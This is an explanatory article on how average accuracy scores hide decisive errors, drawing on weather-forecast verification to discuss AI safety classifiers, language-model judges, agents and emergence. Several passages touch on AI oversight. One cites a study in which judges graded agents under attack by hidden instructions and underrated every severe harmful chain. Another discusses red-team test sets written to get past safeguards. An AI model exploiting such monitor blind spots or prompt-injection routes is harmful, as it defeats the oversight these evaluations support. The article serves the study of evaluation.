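# How average accuracy scores hide decisive errors in AI evaluation

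## Forecasts, outcomes and the table of hits and misses

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what actually happened to judge how good they were. Meteorologists developed many of its methods, but these also apply outside weather. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, counts a prediction of stock prices as a forecast too. People who evaluate artificial intelligence do much the same work when they compare a model's output with a correct answer. In both fields, a system can be close to the truth on average and still be wrong in the few cases where someone has to act.

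Part of the difficulty is that two ways of scoring forecasts can lead to very different judgments of the same system. A continuous score averages the size of the errors over all cases. The other method turns each forecast into a yes or a no and counts how often it was right.

### From a number to a decision

A system gives a number, such as inches of snow, a grade or a probability. An outcome follows, or a human annotator supplies the correct answer. Someone picks a threshold, treats every number at or above it as a "yes", and acts on the result. The outcome usually needs a threshold too, such as how much snow counts as a winter storm.

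Under the US National Weather Service's public *WFO Winter Weather Products Specification* (2023), forecasters decide whether to issue a snow warning by comparing the midpoint of the snowfall range they expect with a local criterion. Where the criterion is 6 inches, a forecast of 4 to 8 inches calls for a warning and a forecast of 3 to 6 inches does not. Forecasters should issue a warning when they are at least 80% confident that the storm will meet the criterion, and a watch, which gives people time to prepare, at 50%. The Service calls these rules guidance rather than strict thresholds, so a forecaster may warn of a lighter snowfall if it will arrive at rush hour.

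A safety classifier, a model that estimates whether a prompt or response is harmful, works the same way. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, together with a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI does not disclose the threshold that connects the two. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) let the user choose the threshold. Their classifier gives a risk score from 0 to 100, and they suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose platforms. A response that scores 45 is therefore classified as unsafe on a strict or moderate platform and acceptable on a loose one. The outcome that the score is checked against also depends on the platform, because annotators place each test item in one of five tiers of severity and the platform's strictness determines which tiers count as unsafe.

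People often set the threshold without much thought. Developers of safety classifiers commonly use 0.5, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two widely used classifiers had their best F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1. F1 takes both misses and false alarms into account.

The third case is the language model used as a judge, which grades another system's output against written instructions. Its grades become decisions once someone sets a level that blocks a release or shuts an agent down. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three leading models grade 188 records of AI agents at work, most of them under attack by hidden instructions. The scale ran from 0, no harmful effect, to 6, a chain of harmful actions that grow worse step by step, and a computer program supplied the reference grades. The judges were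 off by an average of 0.08 to 0.35 of a level, but all three graded every true level 6 as a 4. An operator who shut agents down at level 5 would have let all of those chains pass. Only three records were true level 6s, too few to estimate how often judges make this error. The average hides these errors because three errors of two levels each, spread over 188 records, add only about 0.03 of a level to a judge's average error.

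### Scores that average the size of errors

Ten days of temperature forecasts, which JWGFVR uses as its worked example, are enough to define the usual continuous scores.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (°C) | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Observed (°C) | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Error | 6 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

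The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Here the absolute errors add up to 28 °C, so the mean is 2.8 °C. The mean squared error squares each error before averaging. The squares add up to 100, so the score is 10. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Day 1 accounts for 6 of the 28 degrees of absolute error, but 36 of the 100 in the sum of squares.

Day 1 was also the only day below freezing, so anyone who relied on these forecasts to decide when to grit a road would have missed the frost. If the errors of the first and last days were swapped, the forecasts for those days would be −2 °C and 30 °C, and they would have predicted the frost. Both averages would stay the same, because neither depends on which days the errors fall on.

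The Brier score is the standard continuous score for probabilities. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain has a squared error of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

The score comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which summed over both classes, rain and no rain, so the original version runs from 0 to 2. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Both figures are half as large in the modern version.) Comparison with a constant forecast matters a good deal when the event is rare. If something happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 1% gets a nearly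 perfect modern Brier score of 0.0099 without being able to tell one day from another.

Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by choosing a forecast for the sake of the score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives them a worse expected score.

The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Absolute error is not proper, as *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson) shows. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% and states *p* can expect an absolute error of 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is smallest when the forecast says rain is impossible. Meteorologists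 use the term "hedging" for issuing a forecast that differs from one's real judgment to get a better expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term "proper" to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least to 1952. A proper score removes a reason to misreport, but it doesn't make the forecaster's beliefs accurate. Calibration, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, has to be checked separately.

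### Four cells and five ratios

Once a threshold has turned forecasts and outcomes into yes or no, every case falls into one of the four cells of a contingency table. The letters below follow *What is a contingency table?*, a EUMeTrain training page for meteorologists. In this invented example, a safety classifier checks 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 50 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
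|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | *a* = 40 (hits) | *b* = 60 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | *c* = 10 (misses) | *d* = 890 (correct negatives) | 900 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, (*a* + *c*) divided by the total. Here it is 5%. It describes the world or the test set, not the classifier.

The hit rate, *a*/(*a* + *c*), is the share of events that the classifier flagged. It flagged 40 of 50, or 80%, and missed the other 20%. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) uses a related but stricter measure for language-model judges, called the critical-miss rate. This is the share of truly severe cases that a judge rates as minor or acceptable. The smallest judge in the study had a critical-miss rate of 44% when the largest judge's grades were treated as the truth.

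The false alarm ratio, *b*/(*a* + *b*), is the share of warnings that were wrong. In the example, 60 of the 100 flags fell on harmless responses, so the ratio is 60%. The false positive rate, *b*/(*b* + *d*), is the share of non-events that the classifier wrongly flagged, which is 60 of 950, or 6.3%. Both measures have the same numerator, but their denominators differ, and the difference is large when events are rare.

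Frequency bias, (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *c*), is the number of warnings divided by the number of events. Here it is 2, because the classifier flagged twice as many responses as were dangerous. A classifier can have a frequency bias of 1 and still perform badly, for example if 50 responses are dangerous and it flags 50 others.

None of these ratios is enough on its own. A classifier that flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate but also a false positive rate of 100%. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is not enough either. It is 93% in the example, while a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 95%. Critics noticed this problem long before there were classifiers. According to CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, American tornado forecasts of 1884 were 96.6% correct, but never forecasting a tornado would have been 98.2% correct.

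### The same ratios under other names

Machine learning uses the same table with different labels. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), a history of these measures, describes how separate fields repeatedly rediscovered and renamed them.

| Formula | Weather forecasting | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | hits, false alarms, misses, correct negatives | true positives, false positives, false negatives, true negatives |
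| *a*/(*a* + *c*) | hit rate, probability of detection | recall, true positive rate |
| *a*/(*a* + *b*) | success ratio | precision |
| *b*/(*a* + *b*) | false alarm ratio | one minus precision |
| *b*/(*b* + *d*) | false alarm rate, probability of false detection | false positive rate |
| (*a* + *c*)/total | base rate, climatological frequency | prevalence |

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate, in the fourth and fifth rows, are different quantities, but even specialists confuse them. *False alarms and close calls*, an article on the accuracy of American weather warnings, gave the national "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76. This figure was actually the ratio, meaning that about three warnings in four were wrong. A rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters had issued a warning on 76% of the occasions when no tornado came. A correction by the same authors, *False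 Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), also examined 26 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals that used the terms, and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. "Hit rate" is also ambiguous. A US government page, *Hazards Assessment Verification for Heavy Precipitation* (2008), uses it for overall accuracy. The only reliable way to tell which quantity a term refers to is to check the formula.

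*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested several classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. Llama Guard had 4,241 hits, 1,520 misses, 29 false alarms and 571 correct negatives. It caught 74% of the harmful prompts (the hit rate). Its 29 false alarms were 4.8% of the harmless prompts (the false positive rate) but under 1% of all the prompts it blocked (the false alarm ratio), because the two rates have different denominators.

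That false alarm ratio depends heavily on the test set, in which nine prompts out of ten were harmful. If only 5% of prompts were harmful and the classifier kept the same hit rate and false positive rate, it would rightly block about 368 of every 10,000 prompts and wrongly block about 459, raising the false alarm ratio to 56%. Those two rates would probably also differ on real traffic, because the test prompts were written to get past safeguards. Even if they stayed the same, a false alarm ratio measured at one base rate would not hold at another.

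### Decisive outcomes

Only some cells in a table of hits and misses deserve attention. If a forecast of 17 °C is a degree too high, people dress a little too lightly. A decisive outcome is a category, such as event or no event, pass or fail, or critical or not, on which an action with serious consequences depends. Frost on a road is decisive for the crew that grits it, and a dangerous response is decisive for the company that must block it. Whether an outcome is decisive depends on who is acting and what they stand to lose, so evaluators cannot determine this from the data alone.

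Meteorologists make a related distinction between a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, and its value, meaning how much it helps someone make a better decision. JWGFVR mentions a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality and almost no value. Fog at an airport is the opposite case, because missing it does so much harm that forecasters may be right to deliberately predict it too often and accept many false alarms. Such forecasts will look poor under a score that squares the errors, even though they may be what the airport needs.

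Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give errors on decisive outcomes relative to average error. A plain average gives them the same weight as any other error of the same size. The strictest alternative is to fail a system for a single miss of the worst kind, however good its average. Most users need a weighting somewhere between these two, and a reason for choosing it.

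## How a small average error can accompany wrong decisions

A plain average can hide bad decisions for several reasons, and the remedies differ. The decisive cases may be too rare to affect the average, or the errors may fall close to the decision threshold. Forecasters may avoid extreme values because those score worse. Evaluators may judge a long task by the average over its steps when one wrong step can ruin it.

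### Rare cases barely move an average

A safety classifier that never flags anything loses little accuracy when dangerous responses are rare. If 20 responses in 10,000 are dangerous, it misses all 20 and is still 99.8% accurate.

Continuous scores have the same weakness. Suppose 0.2% of cases are critical and a developer has two versions of a judge that grades from 0 to 100. The old version is off by 5 points on average, on critical and ordinary cases alike. The new version is off by an average of 4.8 points on ordinary cases and 60 on critical ones. Its overall average error is 4.91 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would switch to it.

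An average can also hide weak results on common groups of cases. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six language models and 12 graduate students to grade items from six benchmarks. With all the items pooled, the grades within each panel were highly consistent, but the models agreed much less on the benchmarks of open-ended quality. Reporting each group separately reveals such weak results, as long as someone has labeled the cases that matter.

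### Small errors near the threshold

An error changes a decision only if it moves a score across the threshold. Suppose a response needs 70 points out of 100 to pass. One judge grades responses that deserve 69 or 71 and is off by 2 points every time, turning each 69 into a 71 and each 71 into a 69, so all of its decisions are wrong. Another judge grades responses that deserve 50 or 90 and is always off by 8. Its grades are 42, 58, 82 or 98, so all of its decisions are right, although its mean absolute error is four times as large.

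The mean absolute error limits how many decisions can flip, but only in combination with the number of cases near the threshold. Let *y* be the true score, *x* the judge's score and *t* the threshold. When a decision flips, *x* and *y* are on opposite sides of *t*, so the error |*x* − *y*| is at least the distance |*y* − *t*| from the true score to the threshold.

Now choose any distance δ. Flipped cases whose true scores lie within δ of the threshold cannot outnumber all the cases in that band. Every other flipped case has a true score at least δ from the threshold, so the judge must have been off by at least δ. Each error of that size adds at least δ to the total, which means that the share of such cases is at most the mean absolute error divided by δ (a result known as Markov's inequality). Adding the two limits gives the bound:

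flip rate ≤ share of cases with |*y* − *t*| < δ + mean absolute error / δ

The bound holds for every δ, so an evaluator can try several values and use the lowest bound. Suppose a judge has a mean absolute error of 2 points, and 5% of true scores lie within 10 points of the pass mark, 10% within 20 points and 30% within 40. The bound is 25% when δ is 10, 20% when δ is 20 and 35% when δ is 40, so at most 20% of the decisions are wrong.

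The true rate of flipped decisions can be far below the bound. For the judge that was always off by 8, no true score was less than 20 points from the pass mark, so a δ of 20 gives a bound of 8/20, or 40%, although the judge flipped no decisions. Another judge with the same average error could reach 40% by raising four responses in ten from 50 to 70 and grading the rest perfectly. An evaluator who knows the mean squared error can divide it by δ² and use the result as the second term instead. For the judge that was always off by 8, this lowers the bound to 64/400, or 16%.

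Even a good bound on the flip rate offers little protection when critical cases are rare. If they make up 0.2% of the total, a judge could get all of them wrong and still have a flip rate of only 0.2%. With a δ of 20, ruling this out would require a mean absolute error below 0.04 points, even if no true scores lay within 20 points of the pass mark. Few judges will be that accurate, so evaluators have to count the flips among critical cases directly.

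### Forecasts that stay in the middle

Even a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the evidence can miss every event when they have to give a single number and want the best average score.

A forecaster can have the smallest possible average error and still miss every event. Suppose a quantity has a 30% chance of being 100 and a 70% chance of being 0, and anything above 50 counts as an event. The expected squared error of a forecast *f* is 0.3(100 − *f*)² + 0.7*f*², which is smallest when *f* is 30, the mean. The expected absolute error is 0.3(100 − *f*) + 0.7*f*, which is smallest when *f* is 0, the median. Both forecasts are below 50, so over 1,000 such occasions, a forecaster who minimized either error would predict none of the roughly 300 events. A forecaster who always said 100 would predict every event, but with an expected squared error of 7,000, compared with 2,100 for a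 forecast of 30.

The effect is usually less extreme, but it grows as events get rarer. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the forecasts that minimize squared error account for half of the variance. These forecasts are also normal, but their standard deviation is only 0.71 times that of the outcomes. About 16% of outcomes but only 8% of forecasts are more than one outcome standard deviation above the mean. At two standard deviations, the figures are 2.3% and 0.23%. The frequency bias is 0.5 for the more common event and 0.1 for the rarer one. Even if every warning were correct, the forecaster would catch only about a tenth of the rarer events.

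This may be one reason why AI weather models underpredict records. Asking for a probability avoids the problem, because a forecaster who says "30%" tells users how likely they think the event is. Users can then decide whether 30% is enough to act on, given how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

### Long tasks that need every step to be right

AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, can have a high average accuracy per step and still fail most of their tasks. If each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing an *n*-step task is *p*ⁿ. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this formula to show how quickly the chance of success falls as steps are added, even at 99% accuracy per step. The table extends the calculation to more accurate agents.

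| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that the formula also implies that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task falls to *s* after about ln *s*/ln *p* steps. For a 50% chance, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would look trivial on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

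The 37% success rate in the table assumes that errors occur independently. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 100 steps each and gets 99% of all steps right, which leaves 100 errors. If all the errors fall in one task, the other 99 tasks succeed, but if each task contains one error, none succeeds. The same per-step accuracy is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99%.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn a model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, about half the runs would still be free of errors after 69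 steps. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

The formula also ignores that agents can notice and repair a mistake, though they don't seem to do so often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. It cautions that the data are observational and that task difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since hard tasks produce more errors throughout. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a travel-planning test in which agents that satisfied most of the individual constraints frequently failed to produce a valid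 plan.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. Runs seem either to go well or to derail completely, and researchers cannot yet predict which. Good design can keep errors from compounding. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), researchers broke a task into the smallest possible steps, gave each agent one step at a time, and completed the whole task without a mistake. Accuracy per step helps show where an agent goes wrong, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent needs the success rate on whole tasks.

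### The case for continuous scores

Statisticians object strongly to replacing continuous scores with a count of right and wrong decisions. *Consequences of dichotomization* (Fedorov, Mannino and Zhang, 2008) describes turning a continuous outcome into a yes or a no as harmful for both estimation and hypothesis testing, because it throws information away.

Recording only whether each value exceeds a cutoff discards some of the information about the mean. For a normal variable with a known standard deviation, the share kept is φ²/[Φ(1 − Φ)], where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff and Φ is the share of values below it. With the cutoff at the median, this is 0.159/0.25, or about 64%, so it takes 157 yes-or-no results to estimate the mean as precisely as 100 measurements do. The share kept shrinks as the recorded event becomes rarer. With the cutoff two standard deviations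 above the mean, it is only 13%, and matching the precision of the measurements takes nearly eight times as many cases.

Real data are often not normally distributed. In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a discussion on a statistics blog, one of the researchers involved replied that the data only need to be roughly normal after some transformation, such as taking logarithms. If no transformation does this, a test that uses only the order of the values is still about 95% as efficient as the standard test, and far better than a yes-or-no split.

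Splitting a rating scale into two categories sometimes works better than keeping the full scale. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examined a rating of how well patients respond to lithium. Raters agreed much better at one end of the scale than elsewhere, so a split near that end could outperform the full scale. The sample of raters was small and highly specialized, but the same could also be true of a judge that recognizes disastrous answers reliably and grades mediocre ones almost at random.

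A larger limitation is that the 64% refers to information about the mean. A continuous score is a good guide to decisive outcomes when the extremes move with the average, and there is evidence that broad measures of this kind often move together. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 language models in which a continuous measure of how well each model predicts text correlated with benchmark scores at about −0.95 (negative because a lower value means better prediction). But benchmark scores are also averages, so they would not reveal a judge that improved on ordinary cases and got worse on critical ones.

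### What a few decisive cases can prove

Another problem with counting decisions is that there are seldom enough decisive cases. If a system's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. When the system misses none, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on *m* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Critical cases, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
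|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

A system that makes no errors on 20 critical cases could still miss one in seven such cases in the long run. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a shortcut for samples of more than 30, which is to divide 3 by the number of cases to estimate the highest plausible complication rate when none has been seen. They were worried about surgeons who reported complication rates of zero after a limited number of operations.

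If only 0.2% of responses are critical, an evaluator who samples at random has to check about 150,000 responses to find 300 critical ones. Test writers usually create critical cases deliberately instead, often by varying a few templates. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that such cases are not independent, because a model that handles one variation will tend to handle the others. If 300 cases come in families of 25 and the correlation within each family is 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 88 independent cases. The upper limit then rises from 1% to a little over 3%, though Kaur treats this kind of correction as a rough approximation.

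Comparing two systems is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut its rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100. Smaller tests can still provide useful evidence. Finding no harmful responses to 299 independent prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but equally strong evidence against a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. These results apply only to prompts like those in the test.

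Some researchers deal with the shortage of failures by making them more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, so testers cannot tell whether additional training made failures rarer. The method reverses the effect of that training on the model's output probabilities until failures appear often enough to count, then extrapolates back to the original rate. This recovers some of the advantage of a continuous score, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the extrapolation.

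### The dispute over abrupt abilities

The choice between continuous and all-or-nothing scores was central to a dispute about how language models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed the jumps in ability mostly to how researchers scored the models.

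If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As models grow and *p* rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of whole answers they get right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. On a test with few questions, the smallest models will probably score zero, which makes the later rise look even more sudden.

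Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition problems. Accuracy jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models were measurably better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the jumps others had identified appeared under two scores, both of which give an answer either full credit or none. For another model family, LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

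The jump in accuracy still matters to someone who needs the sum, because an answer with four of its five digits correct is wrong. But anyone tracking the smooth curve of errors per digit could have seen the jump coming.

Later work confirmed that scoring can create apparent jumps, but also found some jumps that remain under continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared each model's results with its pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On two sets of multiple-choice exams, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The researchers found the same threshold when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer.

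The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues caution that this need not mean progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages a Brier score of 1.5, summing over the options as Brier originally did. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model picks out the right answer better than chance. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that an ability grew smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the original reading of the data, and lists tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation as still changing abruptly after a change of metric.

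*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found limits to what continuous scores can do. The study measured how closely a model's result on each question follows the computing power used to train it. On a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. When that answer was compared only with the other options, that share fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score did not restore it. Predicting which option a model will choose also requires predicting how much probability it gives to each wrong option.

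In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for sudden jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums than it had trained on and one that could not. The groups remained distinct under a continuous error score. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump.

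*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual models through training. The probability a model gave to the correct next word or symbol, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. The jump happened as the model learned which earlier parts of the text to draw on, known as its attention patterns. When the researchers copied the learned attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability at once. The largest model studied had 410 million parameters, so the study does not settle how often such jumps occur in today's leading models, which are far larger.

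## Threat scores and the correction for chance

The American tornado forecasts of 1884 prompted the first thorough discussion of what is wrong with a high average accuracy score and what to use instead. Twice a day from March to May, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, stated whether conditions were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. A forecast of tornadoes counted as correct only if a funnel cloud appeared in the district during the forecast period, usually eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pooled the published results in a contingency table.

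| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | *a* = 28 | *b* = 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | *c* = 23 | *d* = 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The table shows that Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%), and that never forecasting a tornado would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%). A month after the results came out, a letter to *Science* signed "G." objected that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could average 95% by never predicting a tornado. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, though there is no proof. Gilbert did make the same objection under his own name that September, adding that such a forecast needed no "study of the meteorological record". Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reproduces the passage, in which Gilbert also calls Finley's progress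 encouraging. Gilbert objected that Finley had treated forecasting a rare event and forecasting its absence as equally difficult.

Over the next decade, Gilbert and others proposed several scores that are still in wide use, mostly under names that later researchers gave them.

### Gilbert's two scores

Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the correct negatives. The threat score is the number of hits divided by the number of occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

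threat score = *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*) = 28/123 = 0.228

Someone who never forecasts a tornado now scores 0. Murphy says that Palmer and Allen reinvented the score in 1949 and gave it its present name. They were checking rain forecasts, and in most cases rain was neither forecast nor observed. Another group reinvented it in 1975 as the critical success index.

Forecasts with similar accuracy can have very different threat scores. Finley reported four sets of forecasts, with accuracies between 94.3% and 98.6%. Beh calculates that their threat scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.50.

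Gilbert was not satisfied with this score, because a forecaster with the same skill would get a higher mark when the event was more common. Some hits are also luck. Finley forecast tornadoes on 100 of 2,803 occasions, and they occurred on 51. If he had placed his 100 warnings at random, he could have expected 100 × 51/2,803, or 1.82 hits. Gilbert subtracted these from both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

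(28 − 1.82)/(123 − 1.82) = 26.18/121.18 = 0.216

Meteorologists now call the corrected score the equitable threat score or the Gilbert skill score, though it may not be truly equitable. The correction is small here because, as CAWCR points out, chance explains only about two of Finley's hits. But it makes the score the same whether "tornado" or "no tornado" is treated as the event. With "no tornado" as the event, the plain threat score jumps to 2,680/2,775, or 0.966, while the corrected score stays at 0.216.

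### Peirce, Doolittle and Heidke

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another score in November 1884, in a short paper that also contained a formula for the profit from forecasts. Peirce imagined two witnesses. An infallible one answers a share *i* of the questions, and an ignorant one answers the rest at random, saying "yes" with probability *j*. Together they would forecast a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* of the tornadoes, which is the hit rate. They would also give a warning on a share (1 − *i*)*j* of the occasions without a tornado, which is the false positive rate. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves *i*:

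Peirce skill score = *a*/(*a* + *c*) − *b*/(*b* + *d*) = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's table is therefore what we would expect if the infallible witness had answered 52.3% of the questions and the ignorant witness had answered the rest, saying "tornado" about 5.5% of the time.

The mathematician Myrick Doolittle also wanted to credit forecasters for warnings that came true. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his no-tornado forecasts. The difference, 0.271, is now known as the Clayton skill score. Doolittle multiplied it by Peirce's score, which gives 0.142. This product is the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, 0.377, which machine learning researchers call the Matthews correlation coefficient. Squaring removes the sign, so a forecaster who was wrong every time would get a perfect Doolittle score of 1.

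The Heidke skill score corrects accuracy itself for chance. Random forecasts with the same number of warnings as Finley's would be right about 2,655.6 times, counting both hits and correct negatives. Finley was right 2,708 times, and a perfect forecaster would be right 2,803 times:

(2,708 − 2,655.6)/(2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4/147.4 = 0.355

Put another way, Finley made 95 errors, 35.5% fewer than the 147.4 that random forecasts would be expected to make. Paul Heidke published the score in 1926, but Murphy found that Doolittle had derived it in 1888, without claiming that it had any scientific value. The score is also known as Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters.

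### Why one table earns such different marks

Most of these scores start from the 26.18 hits that Finley made beyond the number expected by chance, but they divide it by different quantities.

| Score | Divisor | What the divisor is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 50.07 | hits beyond chance for a perfect forecaster | 0.523 |
| Heidke | 73.68 | half the errors expected from random forecasts | 0.355 |
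| Clayton | 96.43 | hits beyond chance if every forecast had come true | 0.271 |
| Equitable threat | 121.18 | occasions with a tornado forecast or observed, minus lucky hits | 0.216 |

Peirce's divisor depends only on the number of tornadoes, but the other scores' divisors grow with the number of warnings. Finley issued about twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes, so his other scores are lower. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, attributes the excess warnings mostly to gaps in the observer network, which would have made some hits look like false alarms. If the number of warnings had equaled the number of tornadoes, the Peirce, Heidke and Clayton scores would have been identical.

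### F1 is the threat score on another scale

The F1 score for classifiers is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*). It differs from the threat score only in counting each hit twice. Since 2 − F1 equals 2(*a* + *b* + *c*)/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), dividing F1 by it gives

F1/(2 − F1) = *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*) = threat score

Finley's F1 is 56/151, or 0.371. The threat score equals F1/(2 − F1), which gives 0.371/1.629, or 0.228. On a single test set, F1 and the threat score always rank classifiers in the same order, but their averages over several test sets can rank them differently. A classifier with threat scores of 0.1 and 0.9 on two sets has the same average threat score as one that scores 0.5 on both, but their average F1 scores are 0.56 and 0.67.

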